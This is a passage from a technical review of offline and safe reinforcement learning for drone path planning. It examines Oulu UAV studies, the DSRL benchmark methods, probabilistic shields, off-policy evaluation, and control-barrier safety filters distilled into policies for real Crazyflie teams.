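The fall from 12.20% to 3.79% comes from meta-learning, because the two policies differ only in their starting weights. Eldeeb and Alves credit it to learning the distribution of outcomes, but both policies do that, using quantile regression.

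The comparison also stops after 20 rounds, when the policies with random starting weights are only partly trained. They need more than 50 rounds to converge. The table is good evidence that meta-learning saves training time, but it doesn't show that the finished policies would be safer. The time saved also matters less in offline training, because no drone has to fly.

Data from a new site are harder to get. *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb and Alves, 2025) tests a drone on a new task with only 500 recorded transitions, the equivalent of five 100-step flights. After 50 rounds of training, the policy that started with weights from eight other tasks reached an age of information of 6 and a transmission power of 1.6 milliwatts. Conservative Q-learning from random weights reached 28 and 6 milliwatts, and the online learner reached 7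 and 2.2 milliwatts.

The same study added an area of heavy rain that interrupts the radio link, a condition absent from the training tasks. After 100 rounds, the policy with meta-learning had almost no interruptions, compared with about 20 for conservative Q-learning. The policy learned where the rain was from recordings of the rainy sites. Its state contains no information about the weather, so the finished policy couldn't detect rain that moved during a flight, although Eldeeb and Alves describe the result as resilience to sudden conditions.

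### How many recordings are enough

The studies differ in what they ask of the drones, so their dataset sizes aren't directly comparable. In most of them, having less data mattered more for some methods than for others:

| Task | Recorded data | Effect of less data |
|---|---|---|
| Three drones, 15 sensors, risk area | 16% or 6% of the online learner's transitions | At 6%, separately trained drones fell well behind jointly trained ones |
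| One drone, ten sensors, risk area | 3,000 transitions | Not tested |
| One drone, ten sensors, new objectives | 500, 300 or 100 transitions | Conservative Q-learning got much worse, and the version with meta-learning changed less |
| Two drones, ten sensors, new sites | 5,000 transitions | Rewards became lower and less stable |
| One drone, ten sensors, free movement | 10,000 to 50,000 transitions | A diffusion policy barely changed, while the other methods got much worse |

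The smallest datasets are more informative than their size suggests, because 500 transitions drawn from an online learner's memory can come from many different flights and include different actions in similar states. Five consecutive flights by one pilot would contain as many transitions but probably much less variety.

The quality of the data also affects how useful the conservative term is. In *Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Energy-Efficient UAV-Assisted Wireless Networks*, the drone can move in any direction instead of from square to square. Its policy starts with a random action and removes the noise in steps until the action resembles the recorded ones and has a high estimated value. The best version weighted these two aims equally and left out the conservative term. Adding the term made the policy perform worse, probably because imitating the recorded actions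 already kept it close to the data.

Conservative Q-learning did relatively well on poor recordings but didn't make full use of good ones. An operator may gain little from the conservative term if the policy already imitates good flights. These results come from a study with no risk area, so they don't establish whether a policy would be safe without the term.

### The unsafe flights behind the logs

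The biggest weakness of this work is that the recordings in all six Oulu studies come from an online learner that had trained by trial and error in the same simulated world. The three drones learned online until their policies converged, and Eldeeb and colleagues then selected 6% or 16% of the transitions. For the single drone and the two-drone team, the data were the last 10% of the online learner's experience.

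The 3,000 transitions for the single drone thus imply about 30,000 steps of online learning. If the learner spent 10% of them in the risk area, as its finished policy did, it received about 300 penalties before the dataset was complete. The true number was probably higher, because an untrained policy has not yet learned to avoid the area. At 25 metres per second, the speed in the diffusion study, 30,000 moves of 100 metres would take 33 flying hours. A real drone facing a real hazard would suffer the damage while collecting the data, before offline training began.

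In *AERIS* (2026), a study of drone teams that combine communication with sensing, simulated online learners triggered collision-risk events before their policies became useful. Keeping only the last 10% of the recordings removes much of this dangerous period from the dataset, but drones must still fly through it to produce those recordings.

Real logs lack the variety of the online learner's data, so the online learner is not a convincing stand-in for whatever produced an operator's existing logs. A conventional route planner may take the same action every time it is in a similar state. Conservative Q-learning on its logs would then mostly learn to copy it, because the logs would contain no alternatives. A log would contain no detours to learn from if all its flights crossed the risk area, and no penalties if they all avoided it. Ma and colleagues' learner could find a safe route because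 its data included many poor flights from early in training. The Oulu studies would be much stronger if they had also trained on flights by a fixed planner or a human pilot.

The studies also used the simulator after training. Eldeeb and colleagues tested their policies in simulated flights after each round, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings such as the strength of the conservative term by flying the resulting policies in the simulator. A team with only logs can't do this, and would have to choose among its policies using the recordings or accept some risk on the first flights.

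Finally, the grid world leaves out most of what makes flying dangerous. A drone moves one square or hovers, with no momentum, gusts or tracking errors, and nothing happens if two drones occupy the same square. A crane or a tree would fit inside a single 100-metre square, so a real drone would need another planner to avoid it. The results are evidence about choosing routes between sensors, the coarsest level of trajectory planning.

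Even at that level, an operator who knows where the risk area is could more simply forbid those 20 squares, which would reduce the time spent there to zero. None of the Oulu policies explicitly limits that time. Learning from recordings is useful for hazards that nobody has mapped, such as a spot where the radio link often fails. The log must then contain enough of those failures for the policy to learn where they happen, and enough flights by other routes to show how to avoid them.

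## Learning cost limits from recordings and testing a planner before it flies

The Oulu policies had no limit on the time they could spend in the risk area, but offline learning can include one. The log then needs a cost as well as a reward for every time step. In a simulator, a policy's cost can be measured by running new flights. An offline learner has to estimate it from old flights, and nothing corrects an estimate that is too low until the drone flies.

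### Two drone tasks with a cost limit

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) introduced DSRL, a public collection of recordings for 38 simulated tasks, two of which involve a drone. In DroneRun, the drone earns reward for flying fast along a corridor, and a time step costs 1 if the drone crosses the corridor's invisible sides or breaks a speed limit. In DroneCircle, the drone earns reward for flying fast around a circle, and a time step costs 1 if the drone leaves a permitted zone that is narrower than the circle.

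| | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flights | 1,990 | 1,923 |
| Maximum length of a flight | 200 steps | 300 steps |
| Numbers describing the drone's state | 17 | 18 |
| Highest total cost of a recorded flight | 140 | 100 |

The recordings come from online learners, as in the Oulu studies. Liu and colleagues trained several constrained learners in the simulator, varied their cost limits and pooled the flights. They then removed flights whose reward and cost were close to those of many others. The resulting log is much more varied than a delivery company's would be and contains plenty of violations.

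To compare policies, the benchmark divides the cost by the limit:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}$$

Here C is the policy's average total cost per test flight, κ is the limit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A policy passes if the result is at most 1. The reward is scaled so that the worst recorded flight scores 0 and the best scores 1. A policy that does worse than every recorded flight scores below 0.

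The requirement for passing is fairly mild. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the limits for the drone tasks as 10, 20 and 40. Under the loosest limit, a drone can spend a fifth of a DroneRun flight out of bounds. The published figures are also averages over the three limits. If a method's policies have costs of 15, 12 and 16 under limits of 10, 20 and 40, the normalised costs are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.83. The method passes even though it exceeded the strictest limit by half.

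### Why high reward often comes with a broken limit

Flying fast earns reward in both tasks but makes violations more likely, so the recorded flights with the highest rewards tend to have high costs. A policy that imitated all the DroneCircle recordings earned a reward of 0.72 at three times the permitted cost. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues call such data "tempting". Offline methods usually keep the new policy close to the recorded actions to avoid errors on unfamiliar ones, but if the recorded flights broke the limit, staying close to them breaks it too. Yao and colleagues therefore train on artificial flights, generated to have low cost and high reward. A learned model predicts the costs of these flights, so an error in that model can make a dangerous flight look safe.

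A cost limit also makes small estimation errors matter more. If a learner underestimates every policy's reward by 10%, it still ranks the policies correctly. But if it underestimates costs by 10% and the limit is 20, a policy with a true cost of 22 appears to be within the limit, at 19.8. The Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty on cost, then falls, and the learner takes more risks. Liu and colleagues blame such errors for making methods based on Q-learning too risky in some tasks and too cautious in others. One of these methods, BCQ-Lag, earned the highest reward in DroneRun, but its cost was 5.5 times the limit.

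Liu and colleagues also relabelled some high-cost flights as low-cost and high-reward, and several methods became much less safe. A real log would contain the same kind of error if a faulty sensor missed a near collision.

### Sorting flights into desirable and undesirable ones

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, avoid estimating costs for individual actions. Their method, TraC, judges whole flights:

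1. The software adds up the cost of each recorded flight. Every flight over the limit is undesirable.
2. It ranks the remaining flights by reward. For the drone tasks, the top half are desirable and the bottom half go unused.
3. Desirable flights get a weight between 0.7 and 1 that rises with their reward. Flights over the limit all get a weight of 1, however much reward they earned.
4. A policy learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad. The software keeps a copy as a reference.
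5. The policy then trains further, so that the actions in desirable flights become more likely than under the reference and those in undesirable flights less likely.

The last step treats the policy as a classifier. It gives each flight τ a score ψ and converts the score to a probability that the flight is desirable:

$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \log \rho_t, \qquad P(\text{desirable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi(\tau)}}$$

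Here ρ_t is the new policy's probability of taking the action recorded at step t, divided by the reference's probability of taking it, and α is 0.2 for the drone tasks. The two policies start out identical, so every flight scores 0 and has a probability of 50%. Suppose that after some training, the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to take each recorded action in a ten-step flight. Ignoring the discount factor γ, the score is 10 × 0.2 × log 2 = 1.39 and the probability is 80%. If the new policy is half as likely to take each action, the probability is 20%. Training raises this probability for desirable flights and lowers it for undesirable ones.

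The table compares TraC with the benchmark's older methods. Each figure averages three limits, three training runs per limit and 20 simulated flights per run.

| Method | DroneRun: reward | DroneRun: cost | DroneCircle: reward | DroneCircle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all flights | 0.24 | 2.13 | 0.72 | 3.03 |
| Imitating only flights within the limit | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CDT | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
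| BCQ-Lag | 0.72 | 5.54 | 0.80 | 3.07 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.42 | 2.47 | 0.78 | 3.68 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.52 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| COptiDICE | 0.67 | 4.15 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| TraC | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Only three of the eight methods pass on both drone tasks. CDT, which predicts the next action from the flight so far and a requested reward and cost, earns more reward than TraC on both, but its costs vary more. On DroneRun, Gong and colleagues report an average cost of 0.79 for CDT with a spread of 0.68, compared with a spread of 0.02 for TraC, so some of CDT's policies probably broke their limits. On DroneCircle, TraC does only slightly better than the much simpler method of imitating the flights that stayed within the limit.

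TraC's success on the drone tasks seems to depend mostly on starting from a policy trained to imitate the recordings. Without this step, the normalised cost on DroneRun rose from 0.01 to 6.53. But when Gong and colleagues kept the step and replaced the reference in the formula with a constant, the results on both drone tasks hardly changed.

Sorting flights by their results can class a risky flight as desirable because it happened not to crash. Suppose a log from the yard contains 100 flights straight along the wall and 100 that take the detour, and only hitting the wall counts as a violation. About ten of the straight flights crash. Of the 190 that reach the gate, the top half by reward contains all 90 surviving straight flights, because they are shorter, and only five detours. The desirable set is then almost entirely flights along the dangerous route. Whether the finished policy flies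 along the wall depends on how much weight the designer gives the ten crashes. The benchmark's drone tasks don't test this because, as Liu and colleagues note, chance plays little part in them.

### Staying close to the recordings with a diffusion model

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, estimate costs but add several precautions. They first train a diffusion model to reproduce the actions recorded in each state. To do this, they add random noise to the recorded actions and train the model to predict the noise so that it can remove it.

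A diffusion model can represent very different actions in the same state. Suppose half the recorded flights pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. A simple network that predicts one average action would steer into the pillar, while a diffusion model reproduces both routes. It needs at least ten rounds of noise removal per action, however, which is slow for a drone that needs many commands per second. Guo and colleagues therefore use it only in training, to guide a small, fast policy network:

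$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Q_r is the estimated reward, μ is the diffusion model, and a smaller β keeps the policy closer to the recordings. The distance D_KL is large if the policy often takes actions that are rare in the recordings, but ignoring some recorded actions increases it only a little. The policy can therefore always pass the pillar on the left.

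To guard against underestimating the cost, Guo and colleagues train four cost networks and use the average of their estimates plus two standard deviations. If the networks estimate 7, 7, 11 and 11, the average is 9 and the standard deviation is 2, so the final estimate is 13. With a limit of 10, the policy counts as unsafe, although it would pass on the average alone.

The software raises the reward when this cautious estimate is well below the limit, lowers the cost when it is well above, and does both at once near the limit. These two aims can conflict. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the cost falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The average of these directions, (0, 0.5), doesn't raise the reward. The software therefore first removes from each direction the part that works against the other, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).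 Their average, (0.25, 0.75), raises the reward and lowers the cost.

Guo and colleagues report results for four simulated walking robots with a speed limit. Their policies stayed within the cost limit on all four, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88, but this doesn't establish how the method would do on the drone tasks. The comparison with older methods is also less clear than it looks, because CDT broke the limit on all four robots in their test but passed on the same four in the original benchmark. Its costs in their test were up to six times the limit. Guo and colleagues used a limit of 10 instead of the benchmark's 20, 40 and 80, and they left CDT at its default settings.

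They also prove that a policy close enough to the recorded behaviour can't cost much more than that behaviour did. The bound is too loose to be useful for long flights, because it divides by (1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a distance of 0.01 from the recordings, the bound allows an extra cost of more than 1,400, although the discounted total can never exceed 100. Even a tight bound wouldn't help if the recorded flights exceeded the cost limit.

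*Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate whole trajectories instead of single actions. The method treats the cost limit as a condition that each trajectory should meet, and uses the reward only to choose among those that do. One model can therefore handle several limits without retraining.

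### A shield computed from the log

These methods limit the average cost. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the log to forbid individual actions before the policy learns anything. They call the list of permitted actions a shield and compute it in three steps:

1. The software counts what followed each recorded action in each state, and turns the counts into a range for every transition probability.
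2. A person marks the states to avoid and the states to reach.
3. For each action, the software assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges and computes the chance of failing to reach a target without entering a forbidden state. It blocks the action if this chance exceeds a threshold θ, even when the drone acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The width of the ranges follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound:

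$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

N is the number of times the action was recorded in that state, and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. The true probability should lie within η of the estimate. A yard of 36 squares, with four actions per square and two possible outcomes per action, has 288 transitions. The experiments required 90% confidence that the ranges were right for all of them, so δ_T is 0.1/288.

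The true chance that a gust pushes the drone south is 1% per move. The upper limit that the software calculates for this chance is about 22% after 100 recordings of "east" in a square beside the wall, 7.6% after 1,000, and 3.1% after 10,000. With a θ of 5%, the shield therefore blocks "east" in that square until the log contains several thousand examples of it there.

The shield also fixes Q-learning's problem with the careful pilot's log. It blocks "south" beside the wall without needing a recorded example of that move, because its inputs specify which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe.

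The guarantee applies to each action separately and does not limit the total risk of a flight. With 10,000 recordings per move, the shield permits "east" beside the wall because the worst-case risk is 3.1% if the drone then moves north to safety. It also permits the same move in each following square, so a policy that flies past all ten squares takes only permitted actions but still crashes on nearly 10% of flights, twice the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risk, which they accept to keep the calculation manageable.

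The guarantee also depends on these assumptions:

- The list of states is finite, and the transition probabilities are the same in the new flights as in the log. A windier season would break this.
- Someone knows every unsafe state and every transition that can occur, even if it never occurred in the log.
- Every state has at least one action below the threshold. Where none exists, the software permits the least dangerous action and others close to it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

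Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with two existing methods that improve on the policy that produced the log. One method changes that policy only where the log contains enough data and otherwise copies it, which is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe. The shield also removes forbidden actions from the old policy. They repeated each test 1,000 times, using randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a maze with two ghosts. Shielded policies outperformed unshielded ones mainly when data were scarce. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with little data, shielded policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

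The tests did not use a drone, and the largest problem, the maze, has about 118,000 states. On the 10²⁰-point grid for a full drone model, nearly every state in a log would appear only once. The shield is therefore better suited to choosing routes on a coarse map than to controlling flight.

### Recordings of real flights

The quadrotor study closest to an operator's situation is *Data-driven offline reinforcement learning approach for quadrotor's motion and path planning*, by Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) at Beihang University. They train a policy offline to find its way around obstacles, using an algorithm that measures how uncertain each estimate is given the dataset and makes uncertain estimates more pessimistic. They report that it beat online methods, particularly when all of them learned from recorded data, and that a more general behaviour policy produced better data. The abstract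 describes the workflow as safer because it needs no interaction with the real environment. That would be true with either real or simulated recordings, and the abstract doesn't specify which they used.

Other teams did record real flights, but used them for something else:

| Work | Recordings | What the recordings trained | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford helicopters | Real | A model of the aircraft | Real |
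| Carnegie Mellon's crashing drone | Real | A classifier for camera pictures | Real |
| Swift, Delft and Zurich drones | Real | A simulator or corrections to it | Simulated and real |
| Oulu data-collecting drones | Simulated | The policy | Simulated |
| DSRL drone tasks | Simulated | The policy | Simulated |
| Beihang quadrotor | Not specified in the abstract | The policy | Not specified in the abstract |

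None of these is a confirmed case of offline reinforcement learning on real flight logs followed by tests on a real drone. Such studies may exist, but the benchmark results can't replace them. Liu and colleagues ask other researchers to contribute real-world datasets.

### Judging a new policy from old flights

The benchmark trains policies on recordings but scores them on new flights in the simulator. An operator who has only a log can't run that test, and has to work out what would happen under the new policy from a log in which the old policy made the decisions on most flights.

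Importance weighting answers this by counting some recorded flights more than others. Each flight gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

and the estimated cost of the new policy is the average of w times the recorded cost. Suppose a flight consists of one decision, the old policy goes north 80% of the time, and the new one always does. Flights that went north count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and the others count zero. On average this gives exactly the right answer, and it needs no model of the drone or the wind. Galesloot and colleagues mention an earlier method, HCPI, that uses such estimates to calculate a lower limit on a new policy's reward with high confidence.

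The weights become useless on long flights. If the old policy takes the new policy's action 80% of the time, the chance that a recorded flight matches it for 50 steps is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A log of 1,000 flights has only a 1.4% chance of containing a match. Without one, the estimated cost is zero, however dangerous the new policy is. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 matching flights without a crash to exclude a crash rate above 1%, which would require a log of about 21 million flights. Fifty steps is less than a minute of flight for a planner that picks a waypoint every second, and half a second for a policy that sets thrust 100 times per second.

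The method also needs to know how likely the old policy was to take each action. For a human pilot, someone has to estimate this from the log. If the true probability is 80% at every step and the estimate is 82%, the weight of a 50-step match is 71% too low. If the log comes from a conventional planner that always takes the same action in the same situation, no weighting can show how a different policy would do.

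Importance weighting works better when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one. Suppose the old policy goes north 80% of the time and east otherwise, and the new one goes north 90% of the time. No recorded flight has a weight of zero, and a log of 1,000 50-step flights gives about as much information as 48 flights by the new policy. That is enough to detect a large increase in cost, but not to measure a low crash rate.

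Another approach estimates how often the new policy would visit each state and take each action, relative to the log, so it doesn't need to multiply ratios over a whole flight. COptiDICE uses this idea to learn a policy, but it exceeded the cost limit on both drone tasks. These relative frequencies are hard to estimate accurately for states the log barely covers.

### Models and staged flight tests

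A model fitted to the log makes better use of the data, because a recorded step is useful even if the rest of the flight doesn't match what the new policy would do. A thousand flights of 50 steps provide 50,000 examples of how the drone responds, and the model can combine them to simulate flights that nobody flew. If the policy was trained in the same model, though, it may score well by exploiting the model's errors. A team can reduce this risk by keeping some flights out of training and testing the policy in a second model fitted to them.

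Small errors in a model still add up over a long flight, as Abbeel and Ng's bound shows for the helicopters. A more cautious test could use the ranges that Galesloot and colleagues compute and assume the worst probabilities the log allows. With 10,000 recordings per move, the straight route past the wall would have a worst-case crash rate of 27%, compared with a true rate of just under 10%. A route that passes this test is probably safe, but many good routes would fail it. Neither kind of model would include a new obstacle like the crane in Tolleson.

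Guo and colleagues propose relaxing the offline rule slightly by letting the learner check its cost estimates in a simulator or with a small number of new flights. For a real drone, a team could introduce those flights in stages:

1. The new policy runs on board and proposes actions while the old controller flies. This exposes strange commands without any added risk, but not their consequences.
2. The new policy flies slowly in an empty space with virtual obstacles, and a safety pilot stands by.
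3. The team adds speed, real obstacles and worse weather one at a time, and goes back a stage after a violation.

From the second stage on, the recorded flights come from the drone's own policy, so the team doesn't have to reweight them. The number of flights needed depends on what the team wants to prove. Suppose the limit is an average of 20 time steps out of bounds per flight, and 25 test flights average 10 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 2, so the true average is below about 13.4 with 95% confidence, and the policy meets its limit. If none of those 25 flights ends in a crash, they rule out only crash rates above about 11% at the same confidence level.

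## Crazyflie teams trained behind a safety filter

A safety filter, which corrects dangerous commands, can protect a drone on its first real flight with a policy learned from recordings. It can also protect a drone while it learns, but the data then contain no collisions. Gandhi and colleagues had crashed a drone deliberately to collect examples of collisions.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) addressed this gap in teams of small quadrotors. They trained a policy in simulation behind a safety filter, using a method from offline reinforcement learning, and then flew up to five real Crazyflies with no filter.

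### A speed limit that depends on distance

The filter uses a control barrier function h, which measures how much room the drone has left. It is positive inside a safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a general condition for staying inside, and its simplest version is

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the drone may use up its remaining room. Suppose a drone is 3 metres from a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away, so h is 2 metres. If α is 1 per second, h may shrink at no more than 2 m/s, which is therefore the fastest the drone may approach the wall.

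| Distance to the wall | h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | None |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 m | None, and it must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |

A drone that always flies at this limit is 1.74 metres from the wall after one second and 1.10 metres after three, and it never quite reaches the margin. If a gust pushes it past the margin, the same condition brings it back. Some older conditions required that h never decrease, which would forbid any approach to the wall. The Berkeley quadrotor's takeover rule, by contrast, intervened only at the edge of a computed safe set.

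The example assumes that the drone can change its velocity instantly. For a drone with momentum, Gadipudi and colleagues apply the condition twice, once to h and once to the result. For a flat wall this gives

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ge 0$$

With their values of 2 and 4 for α₁ and α₂, a drone approaching at 2 m/s may still accelerate towards the wall when h is 2 metres, but must brake at 4 m/s² when h is 1 metre. When h is 0.5 metres, it would have to brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated drones can brake at only 6 m/s². In such cases, the filter allows a small violation but penalises it heavily.

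### The smallest correction

The filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_c + \alpha h_c \ge 0 \ \text{ for every constraint } c$$

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear in the command. In the example above, if the policy proposes 5 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

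In a team, every pair of drones needs its own constraint. Suppose two drones may approach each other at no more than 1 m/s, but one drone's proposed velocity is 3 m/s towards the other, which is hovering. Slowing only the moving drone takes a correction of 2 m/s, which is 4 when squared. Slowing it by 1 m/s and moving the hovering drone away at 1 m/s gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the filter chooses this option because it has the smaller sum of squared corrections.

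The filter therefore needs every drone's position and proposed command. The number of pairs grows from three with three drones to 190 with twenty. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three drones and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between commands. These figures exclude the time to gather the data. A policy that each drone runs for itself took 0.6 milliseconds at any team size, which is why the researchers wanted to stop using the filter after training.

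### What a learner misses behind a filter

At 3 metres from the wall, proposals of 2, 5 and 20 m/s all lead to the same executed command, next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing". The learner receives no penalty for the unsafe proposals, so training doesn't discourage them. It may even encourage them, because flying faster earned more reward at every speed the filter allowed.

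Gadipudi and colleagues tested this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that trains a value network, the critic, and a policy that favours actions with high estimated value. They trained it behind the filter with three drones and four obstacles, and no drone collided during training. When they switched the filter off, 98.3% of the test flights had a collision.

Aliasing matters less if the filter also runs in deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under this condition, a policy trained behind a filter can perform as well as any safe policy. Learning can still stall. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a cart-and-pole balancing task, critics gave every action the same value, so the policy could not learn which actions were better. Penalizing each correction solved this, and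 Markgraf and colleagues describe such penalties as a common remedy.

The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data. A policy that copies the executed commands perfectly in every recorded state may still drift closer to an obstacle than any recorded flight did, and it would then have no example of how to get away.

Some policies can still track a path well without the filter they trained with. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor with a safety layer that limits its tilt to 60 degrees. With the layer off, its average sideways error was 6.7 cm, compared with 15.7 cm for a policy trained without the layer. They conclude that the policy had learned the limits, but for the flights with the layer off they report only tracking results, not how often the drone exceeded the tilt limit. A drone is also less likely to approach its limits when following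 a smooth path than when crossing paths with two others.

### Learning only from commands the drone executed

To avoid aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues learn from the executed commands and ignore what the policy had proposed. They use implicit Q-learning, an offline method that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. It trains two estimates by minimising

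$$L_V = \big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[Q<V]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2, \qquad L_Q = \big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

V(s) estimates the value of a good recorded action in state s. If τ is 0.5, V settles at the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions worth more than V. If three actions worth 2, 4 and 10 were recorded equally often in some state, V settles at 5.3 when τ is 0.5, at 6.8 when τ is 0.7 (the value Gadipudi and colleagues used), and at 8.7 when τ is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 10 but never exceeds it.

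Implicit Q-learning never looks up the value of an unrecorded action, so it avoids the error that sent the drone in the yard into the wall. It is also less affected by luck than sorting flights by their results, because Q averages over all the outcomes that followed an action. The flights that happened to survive the gusts therefore don't make the dangerous route look good.

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)). With a β of 0.5 and V at 6.8, the action worth 10 gets about 94% of the total weight. Gadipudi and colleagues also give extra weight to moments when the filter intervened.

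Conservative Q-learning would have been much slower here because it estimates the values of actions the policy might take next, and each of these actions would first have to pass through the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues estimate that this would mean solving 8,192 quadratic programs per training step, which would take about three seconds.

### Near-collisions that no drone had to fly

Implicit Q-learning leaves the gap in the recorded states. To fill it, Gadipudi and colleagues use the filter as a teacher:

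1. At each training update, the software draws 256 arrangements of the whole team. Of these, 40% are artificial near-collisions, in which drones are within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or each other and are heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes.
2. A simple controller proposes a command that would take each drone towards its goal.
3. The filter corrects these commands.
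4. The policy learns to reproduce the corrected commands.

No drone flies these arrangements, even in simulation, so training stays free of collisions. The filter must work well in states the drones have never visited, so the procedure needs a model of the drones and the position of every obstacle.

### How far an imperfect policy can cross the margin

The trained policy will not satisfy the barrier condition perfectly. Gadipudi and colleagues call the shortfall the residual, ν. In the wall example, a drone that approaches at 2.3 m/s where only 2 m/s is allowed has a residual of 0.3 m/s. They prove that for a time step Δt,

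$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_t - \Delta t\,\nu_t$$

If the residual never exceeds a constant ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With ν at 0.3 m/s and α at 1 per second, the drone always stays at least 70 cm from the wall. At that distance, the barrier condition requires the drone to retreat at 0.3 m/s, so a policy that falls short by at most 0.3 m/s won't bring it any closer. Errors therefore don't build up over time, unlike in Abbeel and Ng's bound for the helicopters.

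The proof makes these assumptions:

- The drone starts inside the safe region.
- It moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so it has no momentum.
- α times the time step is less than 1.
- The residual stays below ν in every state the drone actually reaches.

Training doesn't guarantee the last of these, because it reduces the average residual over the sampled arrangements, not the largest one in flight. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also derive an upper bound on the probability of a collision, assuming that the samples cover the states the drones will visit. The bound is loose, at roughly 5% per time step with the residuals they measured for one of their policies, so the total for a flight exceeds 100% after about a second.

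The bound has an additional term for drones with momentum. In an unfavourable simulated approach, the corresponding error used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues judged the safety of these drones by experiment. The ν/α bound doesn't cover their real flights, which all used policies for such drones.

Tracking how closely a policy imitates the filter during training, as the theory suggests, is still useful. Across 21 policies for drones without momentum, those that imitated the filter more closely collided less often, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

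### Flying without the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues compared their policies with the method in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). That method also trains policies behind a filter and then runs them without one, but it relies on an extra reward for proposed actions that already satisfy the barrier condition. Yang and colleagues used it to train a real humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs.

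Each percentage in this table is the share of 300 simulated test flights that had a collision. In the local-sensing tests, drones detected only what was within 2.5 or 3 metres. In the three-drone tests, each drone had to cross to the opposite side of a circle.

| Scene | Sensing | No momentum: new method | No momentum: CBF-RL | Momentum: new method | Momentum: CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drone, 4 obstacles | Full | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
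| 1 drone, 4 obstacles | Local | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 drones, 2 obstacles | Full | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 23.7% |
| 3 drones, 2 obstacles | Local | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 drones, 4 obstacles | Full | 7.3% | 20.7% | 8.3% | 67.3% |
| 3 drones, 4 obstacles | Local | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The new method had no collisions in the 1,800 flights with local sensing. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate in each scene is about 1%. In the most crowded scene, about 5% of the drones never reached their goal, but the filter itself did no better.

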